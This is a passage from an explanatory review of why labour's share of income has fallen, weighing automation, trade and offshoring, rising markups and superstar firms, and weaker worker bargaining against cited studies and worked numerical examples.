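Here β is the fraction of tasks that machines do, and Z is an index of how productive machines are at those tasks. When Z is 1, capital's share of income equals β. In the ten-task example, β starts at 0.4 and Z at 1, so capital's share is 40 per cent. Automating a fifth task raises β to 0.5. If Z stays at 1, capital's share rises to 50 per cent, but if Z rises to 1.25, capital's share remains at 40 per cent.

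With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, Z reaches 1.25 when machine work becomes 36 per cent cheaper. Each of the five machine tasks then takes 8 per cent of income instead of 10, or 40 per cent in total. The five tasks people still do take 12 per cent each, so labour's share is still 60 per cent, but output per worker has risen by 44 per cent.

Jones and Liu use computers to illustrate both forces. The number of calculations a computer can do per second has risen about a hundred-billion-fold since the Second World War, yet spending on computers has not shrunk to a tiny part of the economy. They attribute this to computers continually taking over new tasks, such as searching for information and controlling machinery. If computers were still used only for their original tasks, their share of spending should have shrunk, much as food's share did when farming became more productive.

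The two forces can balance each other indefinitely. Suppose that every year machines take over 1 per cent of the tasks that people still do, and improve just enough to keep capital's share at 40 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, output per worker grows by about 2 per cent a year. After about 69 years people do half as many tasks, but output per worker has quadrupled and they still receive 60 per cent of income. People never run out of tasks, because machines take over only 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Workers concentrate on fewer tasks and do more of each.

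Growth can continue even if the average quality of machines rises more slowly. In this example, Z approaches a ceiling of 2.5 as β approaches 1. The newest machines do harder tasks and start out less productive, which holds down the average even if each machine improves steadily.

The basic model does not ensure that automation and machine quality advance at matching rates, although Jones and Liu also develop a version in which firms' research choices can produce this balance. Labour's share falls if automation outpaces improvements in machine quality and rises if it lags behind them. Both kinds of progress raise output, so faster growth can accompany either a fall or a rise in labour's share. A slowdown in the improvement of existing machines would reduce both growth and labour's share, which is roughly what happened in the United States.

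In this model, workers do worst when newly adopted machines are only just cheap enough to be worth using and existing machines don't improve. Income per head then grows at a steady rate, and labour's share falls at the same rate. When Jones and Liu fitted the model to American data from 1947 to 2019, they found something like this between 2000 and 2010, when automation surged and the index of machine quality fell. Automation and machine quality had advanced broadly together until the early 1990s, and they did so again after 2010, but more slowly.

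Jones and Liu are interpreting the historical record here rather than testing the model. They chose values of the two unobserved indices for each year to match output per hour and labour's share, so the model was bound to fit.

### Automation measured without the labour share

Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for 1947–2017 have a similar weakness, because the two economists infer automation partly from the fall in labour's share that automation is supposed to explain. If firms in an industry raised their markups, or its unions lost bargaining power, labour's share would fall and the method would wrongly count this as displacement by automation. Grossman and Oberfield say the problem arises because most technical improvements go unrecorded. Researchers therefore often attribute to technology whatever they can't otherwise explain, which may include the effects of cheaper trade or changing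 tastes.

Karabarbounis nevertheless thinks the task model is easier to refute than theories about the efficiency of capital, because researchers can count robots and routine jobs. Restrepo's review covers much of this evidence. He and Daron Acemoglu studied American industries in the 1990s and 2000s and found that going from no robots to ten per thousand workers raised an industry's value added by 12.5 per cent, reduced its employment by about 6 per cent and lowered its labour share by 5 percentage points. Advances in robotics in Japan and Europe drove much of the adoption, so wage disputes or pricing at American firms are less likely to explain the result.

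Studies of individual firms also link automation to a lower labour share. French manufacturers that adopted robots between 2011 and 2014 increased value added by 20 per cent and employment by 10 per cent relative to other firms, while their labour share fell by 4.3 percentage points. Danish adopters expanded by similar amounts and cut production workers' share of the wage bill by 20 per cent. Some of these firms' growth came at the expense of competitors, so their higher employment doesn't mean that automation creates jobs overall.

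Robots are too rare outside factories to explain the national decline. Manufacturing produces about 14 per cent of American value added, so a 5-point fall in labour's share in every manufacturing industry would lower the national share by only 0.7 points. A broader explanation has to include software and other machinery. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the use of specialised software, robots and dedicated machines such as self-checkouts in 49 American industries from 1987 to 2016. These technologies accounted for about half of the decline in labour's share across industries, and the relationship held after adjusting for changes in markups, sales concentration and union membership.

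Routine jobs, such as processing payrolls or feeding machines, provide another test because they follow explicit rules and so are easier to automate. David Autor and colleagues found that between 1960 and 2000 routine work declined most in the American industries that adopted computers fastest. Grossman and Oberfield cite two further studies in which labour's share fell more in industries that relied more on routine occupations. This evidence avoids the circularity because an industry's past reliance on routine work doesn't depend on what later happened to its labour share. But routine jobs may also be easier to move abroad, so offshoring could explain some of the fall.

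The clearest case of displacement is the much older switch from manual to mechanical telephone exchanges in American cities. Cities switched at different dates between 1920 and 1940, and the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent immediately after a city switched. This is strong evidence that machines replaced people in this task, but the figures don't measure labour's share of the city's income.

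Some studies find no effect on labour's share. Tax breaks for investment in the United States, subsidies for advanced equipment in Finland and cheaper imported automation equipment in France all led firms to expand without reducing it. Restrepo argues that these firms mostly bought more of the machines they already used, or machines for new products, and so moved few tasks from people to machines. That is plausible for Finland, where the programme encouraged firms to develop new products. But if researchers call an investment automation only when labour's share falls, no evidence could count against the theory. They need to establish what the machines do before measuring the effect on labour's share.

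Even good comparisons between industries can give the wrong answer for a whole economy. One study in Restrepo's review classified patents by whether they describe a replacement for human work. It found that labour's share is 1.3 points lower in industries where the proportion of automation patents is one percentage point higher. In most countries, the proportion of automation patents rose by 10 points between 1980 and 2015. Multiplying the two figures would imply a 13-point fall in labour's share, about twice the decline in the average large economy.

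Grossman and Oberfield show how such an exaggeration can arise. Autor and Anna Salomons compared industries in 19 rich countries between 1970 and 2007 and attributed a fall of about 7 percentage points in labour's share to automation. They found that labour's share fell by 0.58 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in productivity. But the same comparison would show a fall of 0.54 per cent if all technical progress were labour-augmenting and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour were 0.65. Labour's national share wouldn't change in the long run under those conditions, because wages would rise throughout the economy, an effect that can't be seen by comparing industries.

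The direct evidence shows that robots and other labour-replacing machines lower labour's share in the firms and industries that adopt them. It doesn't establish how much they have contributed to the national decline, because that depends on how many tasks machines have taken over, which nobody has measured well. Restrepo's work with Acemoglu had found faster displacement after 1987, but he wrote in 2023 that it was not yet clear from the research whether automation had sped up since the 1980s.

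## Trade, offshoring and the pattern across countries

Trade and automation both grew quickly in the same decades, and they are the two main explanations for the loss of factory work in rich countries. But if trade is to explain the falling labour share, it has to explain the fall in countries that gained factories too.

Textbook trade theory predicts that opening to trade lowers labour's share in countries with plenty of capital and raises it in countries with plenty of workers and little capital. A capital-rich country such as the United States exports goods that take a lot of capital to make and imports goods that take a lot of labour, so its capital-intensive industries expand and its labour-intensive ones shrink. The reverse happens in a country such as China in the 1990s, where labour-intensive industries expand.

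Labour's share fell in China, India and Mexico as well as in most rich countries, so Karabarbounis concludes that a shift of production between countries can't be the cause. He rejects free movement of capital as an explanation for a similar reason. Capital should flow to the countries where it is scarce, making it cheaper there and more expensive in rich countries. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, as he believes, that would lower labour's share in poor countries but raise it in rich ones.

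Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found more evidence against the textbook mechanism, which implies that most of the change in labour's share should come from income moving between industries. In *Why Is Labor Receiving a Smaller Share of Global Income?*, Dao, Das and colleagues (2017) split the change in 40 countries into movements within and between ten broad industries, and over 90 per cent of it came from within them. In 22 mostly rich countries, using 31 narrower industries, they found that shifts between industries had often raised labour's share, whereas the theory predicts that they would lower it. Shifts between industries mattered more in China because of its move out of farming, but they took workers into industries with lower labour shares, which is also the opposite of what the theory predicts.

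The theory may still describe some countries. Between 1991 and 2014, labour's share fell in 32 of the 54 emerging and developing economies in the IMF data, and rose or stayed about the same in the other 22.

### How offshoring can lower the share in both places

In the textbook theory, countries trade finished goods. Firms now also split the production of a single product into stages and move some of them abroad, which economists call offshoring. This can lower labour's share both in the country the stages leave and in the country they move to.

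Suppose a rich country earns 100, with 40 from assembly and 60 from other work. Workers receive 70 per cent of the income from assembly (28) and 55 per cent of the income from other work (33), so labour's share is 61 per cent. If all the assembly moves abroad, labour's share falls to 55 per cent.

Suppose the receiving country also earned 100, with a labour share of 75 per cent, and assembly adds 25 to its income, less than it was worth in the rich country because wages are lower. If workers still get 70 per cent of what assembly earns, their income rises from 75 to 92.5 while total income rises to 125, so labour's share falls to 74 per cent. The share falls in both countries because assembly's labour share is above the rich country's average but below the receiving country's.

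Assembly and design often belong to the same industry in the statistics. A car maker that keeps its designers and moves its assembly line abroad lowers labour's share within the car industry, so the finding that most of the decline happened within industries isn't evidence against offshoring as a cause.

The rich country's loss also depends on what the former assembly workers do next. If they find jobs in services that earn 40 and have a labour share of 70 per cent, the national share returns to 61 per cent. Dao and colleagues suggest such moves as one reason they find that offshoring has a smaller effect in rich countries than in emerging ones.

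The example assumes that assembly has a lower labour share than other work in the receiving country. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, give two reasons why it might. Work that is labour-intensive by American standards can be capital-intensive by Chinese ones. Foreign firms may also bring technology that makes workers much more productive, while pay stays close to the low local wage. If a worker who used to produce $2 an hour and earn $1.50 now produces $4 and earns $2, labour's share of that output falls from 75 to 50 per cent.

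Dao and colleagues add an explanation based on which jobs firms move abroad. As machines got cheaper, firms in rich countries automated the tasks in which machines could easily replace people. The labour-intensive tasks left to offshore were mostly those in which capital and labour are hard to substitute for each other. Capital is expensive relative to labour in poor countries, but firms doing these tasks there cannot easily use extra workers instead of machines. They have to buy the machines anyway, so capital takes a large share of the income.

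Suppose two tasks each have a labour share of 60 per cent in a rich country, and capital costs three times as much relative to wages in a poor one. In the poor country, the labour share would be 72 per cent for a task whose elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.5, and 46 per cent for a task whose elasticity is 0.5. Moving the second task to the poor country would lower that country's average labour share, even though the task would use more workers per machine than it did in the rich country.

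### Imports and labour's share in American industries

The best-known estimate of trade's contribution comes from Elsby and colleagues, who compared 59 American industries. They measured each industry's import exposure as how much more it would have to produce if the United States made all its imports at home. They compared the change in exposure between 1993 and 2010 with the change in employees' share of the industry's income between 1987 and 2011.

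The share fell most in the industries where import exposure rose most. For each additional 10-percentage-point rise in exposure, employees' share typically fell by a further 8.7 points. Allowing for the price of equipment and for union coverage hardly changed the relationship. Multiplying this effect by the average rise in exposure gives a fall of 3.3 points, out of a national decline of 3.9.

Those figures cover only employees' pay, not the earnings of the self-employed. Elsby and colleagues also say the result is not causal. Differences in import exposure explain 22 per cent of the variation between industries. Multiplying an industry-level effect by a national average risks exaggerating the national effect, as it does in the estimates of automation. For example, if cheaper imports let other industries expand and hire, a comparison between industries will miss part of the benefit to workers.

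The industry figures that Karabarbounis reports make 3.3 points look too high. Manufacturing is about a seventh of the American economy, so even if trade caused the entire fall in manufacturing's labour share, that fall would have lowered the national share by only 1.6 points, about a quarter of the average decline across industries in his data. Imports also hurt service firms that supply manufacturers, and the measure of exposure includes this effect. But labour's share fell by about 9 points in construction, 6 in education and 5 in health care, industries in which few firms compete with imports.

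Other studies of American industries disagree about the direction of the effect. Dreger, Fourne and Holtemoeller (2022) cite one that links a lower labour share to import competition and the use of foreign inputs, but they warn against generalising from the United States, the world's largest importer. Harrison (2024), in *Disentangling Various Explanations for the Declining Labor Share*, cites David Autor and colleagues, who found that labour's share rose in industries facing more import competition. Imports had reduced those industries' value added by more than they reduced pay.

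The timing of the fall in labour's share fits trade better than capital deepening. American imports grew from 10 per cent of GDP in 1993 to about 16 per cent in 2010, and labour's share fell fastest after 2000. If offshoring had left the United States with more capital-intensive work, capital per worker should have grown faster in those years, but its growth slowed. Elsby and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that imports did the most damage in industries where pay was high relative to productivity. Losing that work would lower labour's share without any rise in capital per worker.

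### Technology and global integration in 49 countries

Dao and colleagues tried to separate the effects of trade from those of technology by comparing 31 advanced and 18 emerging economies between 1991 and 2014. They related the long-run change in each country's labour share to three possible causes: technology, trade and financial integration. For technology, they used the fall in the price of capital goods and the proportion of jobs that were routine at the start of the period. For trade, they used total trade and participation in global value chains, where production crosses several borders. A country's participation is high if its exports contain many foreign parts, or if other countries put its parts into their own exports. For financial integration, they used a country's foreign assets and debts relative to its GDP.

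| Possible cause | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Largest cause, about half of the decline | Little effect overall |
| Global value chains | Lowered labour's share | Lowered it, and the largest cause |
| Financial integration | Lowered labour's share | Raised it, offsetting part of the fall |

In advanced economies, global value chains and financial integration together account for about a quarter of the decline in labour's share. Total trade made little difference once value chains were accounted for, which again favours offshoring over the textbook theory as an explanation. The typical country's imports of parts and materials grew by 4 per cent of GDP. An increase of that size is associated with a fall of 1.6 percentage points in labour's share, and a larger fall in emerging economies. Value chains explain almost the entire decline in Turkey but had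 a negligible effect in Brazil, where labour's share rose.

The result for financial integration also bears on the dispute over the elasticity of substitution. Foreign investment makes capital cheaper in poor countries. If that raised labour's share, as these estimates suggest, capital and labour are gross complements there.

The effects of trade and technology are harder to separate than they appear in the table. Cheap computing and communications made it possible to run a supply chain across several countries, so the model's estimate for trade may include some effects of technology. Trade also spreads new machines. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two, but their results hold when they use five-year changes or leave out the years after 2007.

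In the study's own industry data, labour's share of manufacturing income rose in emerging economies as a group, and the sharpest fall was in farming. If incoming factory work had lowered labour's share in these economies, the fall should have appeared in manufacturing. This also makes the evidence that value chains lowered the share in receiving countries weaker than the regression alone suggests, although China has a large weight in these averages and other countries may have had a different experience.

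### Trade agreements and exporting firms

Trade agreements allow a sharper test because they take effect on a known date. González-Rozada and Ruffo (2024), in *Do trade agreements contribute to the decline in labor share?*, studied eight cases in which Latin American countries signed agreements with the United States, the European Union or China. They compared each signatory with a weighted average of countries without such an agreement, choosing the weights so that the two matched before the agreement. They then estimated the agreement's effect as the gap in labour share that opened afterwards.

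Four years after the agreements took effect, labour's share was on average 2 to 4 percentage points of GDP lower than in the comparison group. The whole difference came from real wages being lower than they would otherwise have been. The simple gap between signatories and other countries over two decades was 7 points, so at least 3 points probably had other causes.

Agreements with partners that had more abundant labour had larger effects, as the textbook theory predicts. A middle-income country can be labour-rich compared with the United States and capital-rich compared with China, so the theory may predict that labour's share will rise after an agreement with the United States and fall after one with China. Manufactured exports and industry's share of GDP also grew, most clearly in the countries where labour's share fell significantly, which fits the offshoring explanation. However, the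 effects differed considerably between the eight cases, and governments often make other reforms when they sign trade agreements.

*The Labor Share Squeeze in Latin America* (2018), which covers 20 countries between 1980 and 2014, also finds that globalisation lowered labour's share. It finds that financial integration lowered the share too, whereas the IMF study found that financial integration raised it in emerging economies.

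Harrison's study, revised in July 2025, uses records of millions of firms in France, Germany, Sweden, Hungary and South Korea from 1995 to 2019. She compares the effects of exports, research spending, intangible assets and market concentration together, because studies that examine only one cause tend to attribute the effects of the others to it. A firm's labour share may also affect its decision to export. To limit this problem, she measures other firms' exports rather than the firm's own.

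Greater exporting went with a lower labour share in France, Germany and Sweden, and a higher one in Hungary and Korea. This is closer to the textbook pattern than to a worldwide fall caused by trade. An earlier version of the study, from January 2024, found a strong positive link between exporting and labour's share among Chinese firms. That version ranked technological change first among the causes, while the revision names both globalisation and technology as important. Exports don't measure offshoring directly, though, and a firm that moves its assembly abroad may export more or less as a result.

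### Bargaining when production can move

Offshoring may reduce pay even if firms don't move any work. Harrison models a firm whose workers and owners bargain over its income, knowing what each side could get elsewhere. If they are equally skilled at bargaining, each side receives what it could get elsewhere plus half of whatever the firm earns above the sum of those two amounts.

Suppose the firm earns 100 per worker after paying for materials. A worker who left could get 35 after the costs of changing jobs. The owners could earn 30 by moving their capital abroad, or 10 after paying the moving cost of 20. If the two sides split the remaining 55 equally, the worker gets 35 plus 27.5, or 62.5. If better shipping and communications cut the cost of moving to 10, the owners' alternative rises to 20 and the worker gets 57.5. Labour's share falls by five points even though the factory stays where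 it is.

This would help explain why financial integration lowered labour's share in the IMF's advanced economies, where firms have most to gain from moving to cheaper locations. It would also lower the share even if measured offshoring did not change, so studies that count imported parts would miss it.

Trade could also make it easier for an economy as a whole to replace workers with capital. A country that can import labour-intensive goods can concentrate on making capital-intensive ones, even if no firm changes its methods. Sala and Trivín (2017), in *The Effects of Globalization and Technology on the Elasticity of Substitution*, tested this with data on up to 51 economies between 1970 and 2009. They inferred the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from how labour's share responds to the capital-output ratio, and let that response vary with how open a country is.

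In the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the elasticity was below one but rose with globalisation. Other countries showed no clear pattern. As long as the elasticity stays below one, capital deepening still raises labour's share, but by less as the elasticity rises. In the earlier example, where the capital-output ratio rises from 3 to 4, labour's share climbs from 65 to 71 per cent at an elasticity of 0.6, but only to 66 per cent at 0.9. Openness could therefore have weakened the effect of capital deepening that used to protect labour's share against downward pressures such as automation.

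### Imported machines, parts and raw materials

Trade can also make imported machines cheaper, which could explain a fall in labour's share in rich and poor countries alike. Like the broader argument about cheaper capital goods, this explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one.

Cheaper imported parts lower labour's share if they replace workers more readily than they replace machines. Karabarbounis doubts that economists can assume this, because many imports are capital goods and may replace domestic machinery rather than workers.

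Castro-Vincenzi and Kleinman (2026), in *Intermediate Input Prices and the Labor Share*, argue that rising materials prices have lowered labour's share. Suppose a manufacturer sells goods for 100. It spends 45 on materials, 30 on labour and 15 on capital, and keeps 10 as economic profit. Value added is 55, of which labour gets 54.5 per cent. Materials then become more expensive, and the firm can't easily use less of them, so they account for 55 of every 100 in sales. If profit stays at 10 per cent of sales, 35 remains for labour and capital. If they split this in the same proportions as before, labour gets 23.3 out of a value added of 45, or 51.9 per cent. Profit's share of value added rises from 18 to 22 per cent, although the firm's markup hasn't changed.

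Castro-Vincenzi and Kleinman tested whether materials prices were the cause by comparing American industries and local areas that depended to different degrees on globally traded commodities. They got similar results from the oil shock of the 1970s and from natural disasters in commodity-exporting countries. By a rough calculation, materials prices account for about a third of the changes in the American labour share in recent decades. In a fuller model, they account for 25 to 33 per cent of the fall in manufacturing's labour share in the 2000s.

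This explanation also fits some differences between rich countries. Materials became much more expensive relative to other goods in the United States and Japan, where labour's share of manufacturing income fell sharply. In Europe their relative price barely changed, and labour's share was fairly stable. Unlike the effect of offshoring, this effect can reverse, since labour's share should recover when materials get cheaper, so it explains swings of a decade or so better than it explains a decline that has continued since 1980.

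Karabarbounis regards the role of globalisation as an open question, because no existing model can measure the relative importance of all these channels across countries and industries. His objections are strong against the textbook theory but weaker against offshoring, which can lower labour's share both in the country that moves work abroad and in the country that receives it. The decline in industries with little foreign competition is harder to explain by trade or offshoring. Trade therefore probably accounts for well under the 85 per cent of the US decline implied by the comparison of import exposure. The quarter that the IMF study attributes to global integration in advanced economies is more plausible.

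### Whether trade explains both growth and the falling share

Trade could be an example of the common-cause claim, that some change both raises output and moves income from workers to owners. In the offshoring example, the receiving country's income rises by 25 per cent while its labour share falls by a point. If the factories arrived over ten years, they would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth over that period. Growth would then return to its earlier rate, but labour's share would stay at its new level. A country could therefore grow quickly while its labour share fell, without any lasting link between the two.

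The evidence that incomes can rise while labour's share falls is strongest in emerging economies. Dao and colleagues credit integration with raising incomes there, even as value chains lowered labour's share. Jovanović (2017), writing in the IMF's magazine, argues that falling shares in those countries don't necessarily call for government action, since integration has largely benefited them. That argument doesn't apply everywhere, because under the Latin American trade agreements the fall in labour's share came entirely from lower real wages.

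Trade is less convincing as a common cause of faster growth and a lower labour share in the United States. Growth in output per hour slowed in the 2000s, when imports were rising and labour's share was falling fastest, and growth in hourly pay slowed even more. Offshoring may have kept productivity growth from slowing further, but the United States has had no period in which rising imports brought both a lasting rise in productivity growth and a lower labour share.

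## Market power and weaker bargaining as rival explanations

Cheaper capital, automation and trade all change how or where firms produce things. Labour's share can also fall without such changes, if firms charge customers more or pay workers less and owners keep the extra money. According to EconoTimes, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr included both possibilities in a November 2026 speech, listing industries dominated by fewer companies, weaker bargaining power and technology as the three explanations that research supports.

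### Return on capital and economic profit

The income that workers don't receive is made up of the return on capital, which covers the cost of capital, and economic profit, which is whatever remains. *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai 2020) gives the example of a firm with offices worth $880,000 and laptops worth $70,000. Using the offices for a year costs 5 per cent of their value, and using the laptops costs 41 per cent, mostly because they lose value so quickly. The firm's capital therefore costs $72,700 a year. If its value added is $500,000 and it pays its staff $360,000, it has $140,000 left, of which $72,700 is return on capital and $67,300 is economic profit.

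The split between the return on capital and economic profit shows whether "capital deepening" is the right description of a falling labour share. If firms replaced workers with machines, the return on capital should take a larger share of income. If economic profit grew instead, the firms' owners gained without supplying more capital.

Suppose a firm spends 65 of every 100 on labour and 35 on capital, and an extra unit of output costs as much as the average one. With a markup of 1.1, the firm sells output that cost 100 for 110, so the 65 paid to labour is only 59 per cent of revenue. The table compares markups with other causes of a falling labour share.

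| Change | Labour | Return on capital | Economic profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (markup of 1) | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Machines replace workers | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| Markup rises to 1.1 | 59% | 32% | 9% |
| Markup rises to 1.2 | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| Firms pay workers 9 per cent less than they add to revenue | 59% | 35% | 6% |

A higher markup reduces labour's share and the return on capital in the same proportion, even if the firm adds no new machines. Weaker bargaining reduces only labour's income.

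### A rise in profit

Barkai estimated how the value added of American non-financial corporations was divided among labour, capital and profit from 1984 to 2014. By his calculation, the annual cost of using a dollar of capital fell from 18.9 to 13.3 cents, mainly because interest rates fell. Firms didn't add enough capital to offset this, so the total cost of capital fell from 32 to 25 per cent of value added. Labour's share fell by about seven percentage points, or 11 per cent. Economic profit rose from −5.6 to 7.9 per cent of value added. By 2014 this increase was worth $1.2 trillion a year, or about $14,600 per employee.

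For every dollar of labour costs, these firms had 49 cents of capital costs in 1984 and 42 cents in 2014. Labour's share of costs therefore rose from about 67 to 70 per cent while its share of income fell. That is hard to reconcile with any account in which firms spent more on machines in order to spend less on workers.

One objection is that the profit could be a return on capital that statisticians miss, such as brands, staff training or ways of organising a business. Barkai replies that cheaper finance also lowers the required return on these hidden assets, so their stock would have to grow much faster than output to explain the trend. None of the many scenarios he tried explained the whole rise in profit. Those that explained most of it required hidden capital in 2014 to be worth much more than all the buildings, equipment and intellectual property in the official accounts.

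The starting figure, a profit share of −5.6 per cent in 1984, is more doubtful. It means that American corporations as a group failed to cover their cost of capital that year, when interest rates were very high. If Barkai's method overstates the cost of capital in those years, it also overstates the later rise in profit. He assumes that shareholders always require five percentage points more than the yield on ten-year government bonds. He cites several studies in which this premium was steady or falling, but if it rose as interest rates fell, part of the measured profit is compensation for risk.

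Some of the profit may also be pay that S corporation owners report as profit. If such pay accounts for a third of the fall in the corporate labour share, as Bernstein reports, it would explain about two points of the 13.5-point rise in economic profit.

Karabarbounis recounts that he and Neiman concluded that markups worldwide rose by about 6 percentage points over four decades, which would explain the half of the decline in labour's share that cheaper capital goods did not. He puts the increase implied by Barkai's figures for the United States at about 17 points.

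### Estimating markups from company accounts

Barkai infers market power from what is left after other costs. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates markups firm by firm. Suppose, for example, that using 1 per cent more materials and production labour raises a firm's output by 0.85 per cent. If the firm had no power over its price, it would spend 85 per cent of its revenue on those inputs. If it spends only 70 per cent, its markup is 0.85 ÷ 0.70, about 1.21.

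They applied this method to listed American companies and found that the average markup, weighted by sales, rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The median markup didn't change. About two-thirds of the increase came from sales moving to firms with high markups, and much of the rest came from those firms raising their markups further. Average profit after all costs, including overheads and capital, rose from about 1 to 8 per cent of sales.

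Karabarbounis believes that markups have risen, but says that an increase of this size "does not make economic sense". If an extra unit costs as much as the average unit, a markup of 1.6 implies that economic profit takes 38 per cent of income. Labour receives about 60 per cent, which leaves almost nothing to pay for capital. The estimated rise is also too steep to match the fall in labour's share. If markups had risen from 1.21 to 1.61 throughout the economy while the mix of costs stayed the same, labour's share would have fallen by a quarter, from 62 to 47 per cent. It fell only to 56 per cent in the official series that De Loecker and colleagues cite.

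De Loecker and colleagues answer that an extra unit often costs much less than the average one. A software company spends heavily on development and almost nothing on one more copy, so it needs a high markup to break even. Overheads rose from 15 to 21 per cent of total costs between 1980 and 2016. Once they allow for overheads and for differences between firms, the profit rate that their markups imply for 2016 drops from 38 to 5 per cent of sales, close to what firms recorded. Karabarbounis objects that nobody has explained why fixed costs would have risen so much within industries.

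The answer makes the profit estimates more plausible, but it also weakens the link between markups and labour's share. Overheads include the pay of managers, engineers and sales staff. A markup that covers their salaries moves income from one group of workers to another, and only the part left over as profit lowers labour's share. The firm-level data fit this reading, since a 10 per cent higher markup goes with a labour share only 2 to 2.4 per cent lower, whereas the simple formula predicts about 9 per cent. But this evidence is thin, because companies reported total pay in fewer than a tenth of the observations.

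Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) raised a more basic challenge in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications: Comment*. They found that the original article's code dropped 27 per cent of the observations, mostly because firms hadn't reported their selling and administrative expenses separately. The article didn't mention this restriction, and its method doesn't need those expenses. Ford, Delta Airlines and Citigroup are among the firms that haven't consistently reported them.

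When Benkard and colleagues put the missing firms back, most of the remaining rise in markups came from finance and insurance. That part is largely an accounting error, because the database counts the interest that financial firms receive as sales but usually omits the interest they pay. Without finance, the average markup rose only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016. If the whole economy had followed that path, labour's share would have fallen by a little over two percentage points. They found little or no increase in markups when they weighted firms by costs instead of sales, which Karabarbounis also considers the better way to measure an economy-wide markup.

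De Loecker and colleagues replied to an earlier version of the comment in October 2025. They attributed the new results to small pharmaceutical companies that report costs but hardly any sales. Benkard and colleagues then dropped the whole pharmaceutical industry from the data and got nearly the same result, which seems to settle that point in their favour.

Economists disagree about whether market power has risen across the economy. De Loecker and Eeckhout's survey, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, still concludes that markups, profit rates and stock market values have risen in the United States and elsewhere since 1980. Miller (2024), in *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, questions whether there is an economy-wide trend. Partly in response to Miller, Jonathan Baker and Fiona Scott Morton defend the view that market power has grown, arguing that several studies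 with different methods and different weaknesses agree.

Timing is another difficulty for the original series. It rises steeply between 1980 and 2000 and pauses in the 2000s, but labour's share of corporate income was nearly flat until the mid-1990s and fell fastest afterwards. Falling interest rates might reconcile the two, because profit could have grown in the 1980s and 1990s at the expense of the return on capital, leaving labour's share unchanged. But that would not explain why labour's share began to fall when it did.

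### Superstar firms

Part of De Loecker and colleagues' finding survives the criticism, because sales moved towards firms with high markups in the full data too. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, argue that such shifts explain much of the fall in labour's share. They suggest that globalisation or new technology helps the most productive firms in each industry win sales from the rest. These firms make more profit and spend a smaller part of their income on labour.

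Suppose workers receive 40 per cent of income at the leading firms in an industry and 70 per cent at the others. If the leading firms grow from 20 to 40 per cent of the industry's income, labour's share falls from 64 to 58 per cent, although no firm has changed how it divides its income. This appears in industry statistics as a fall within the industry, and nearly all of the American decline occurred within industries.

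Autor and colleagues found in US Economic Census records since 1982 that sales had become concentrated in fewer firms, and that labour's share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. The fall came largely from income shifting to firms with lower labour shares, and much less from a decline in labour's share at the average firm. They found similar patterns in other countries. Barkai also compared industries, and calculated that rising concentration could account for most of the fall in labour's share. That calculation uses no data on capital, so the doubts about his profit estimates don't apply to it.

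Neither comparison proves that competition weakened. Karabarbounis points out that concentration results from other changes and can come from more or less competition. Concentration would rise whether a retailer took over a market by running more efficient warehouses or by buying its rivals. In his two-firm example, better machines can raise concentration and lower labour's share without either firm earning economic profit.

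Benkard and colleagues' results somewhat support the efficiency explanation. Outside finance, the average firm's own markup fell after 1980, and the overall average rose only because sales moved to firms whose markups were already high. A general weakening of competition should have let existing firms raise their markups. Benkard and colleagues think a shift to capital-intensive technologies, or to new markets with less competition, is more likely than such a weakening.

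### Workers' bargaining power

A firm can also raise its economic profit by paying lower wages, even if it has no better alternative abroad. Suppose it earns 100 per worker, its capital costs 30, and the worker could earn 55 elsewhere. That leaves 15 to bargain over. If a union that used to win 10 of the 15 now wins only 5, the worker's pay falls from 65 to 60 and economic profit rises from 5 to 10.

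Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argued in 2020 that workers' loss of power explains the falling labour share in the United States better than firms' growing power over customers does. One reason they gave is that it also explains how unemployment could fall so low without setting off inflation.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart using profit data. Weaker bargaining on its own would leave the return on capital unchanged as a share of income, and Barkai found that it fell. But the lower cost of capital could have caused most of that fall. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, a drop in the yearly cost from 18.9 to 13.3 cents per dollar of capital reduces the return on capital from 32 to about 27 per cent of income, even if markups stay the same. Estimated markups are ambiguous too. They rise whenever firms spend less of their revenue on production inputs, and Karabarbounis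 notes that those inputs include labour, so the estimates may reflect power over workers as well as over customers.

Changes in labour law are more direct evidence, and Karabarbounis gives two examples. The New Deal of the 1930s strengthened American workers' bargaining position, and some measures of labour's share rose at the time. Germany's Hartz reforms of the 2000s weakened German workers' position, and the decline in labour's share there sped up. Both examples rest only on timing. The corporate measure of the American share fell between 1929 and 1945, and Germany's share was already falling before the reforms.

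The pattern across countries is no clearer. In the average rich country, the proportion of employees with the right to bargain collectively has fallen by about 7 percentage points since the early 2000s. But labour's share also fell in Austria, Belgium, Scandinavia and southern Europe, where that proportion stayed high and fairly stable. Minimum wages fell relative to typical pay in Australia, France and the United States and rose in Canada, Korea and Spain, yet labour's share fell in all six. Elsby and colleagues compared industries within the United States and found little sign that the decline of unions had caused the fall in labour's share there.

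These comparisons are evidence against changes in law and union coverage as the main cause, but less clear evidence against a loss of bargaining power. A union can keep its legal rights and still settle for less when the employer can credibly threaten to move abroad. Bernstein notes that before 2000, labour's share in the United States usually rose when unemployment was low, because workers could push for higher pay, but that in recent years it has fallen despite low unemployment. Weaker bargaining would explain this change, which coverage figures would miss, though automation or rising markups could also lower labour's share when unemployment is low.

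Another reason Karabarbounis is sceptical is that he reads recent studies of individual workplaces as showing that employers' power over pay has been declining. He finds this plausible because the internet and remote work have made it easier to change jobs. If he is right, workers have gained better alternatives to their current jobs, and a bargaining explanation would hold only if the loss of unions outweighed that gain.

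### What rising profits imply for growth

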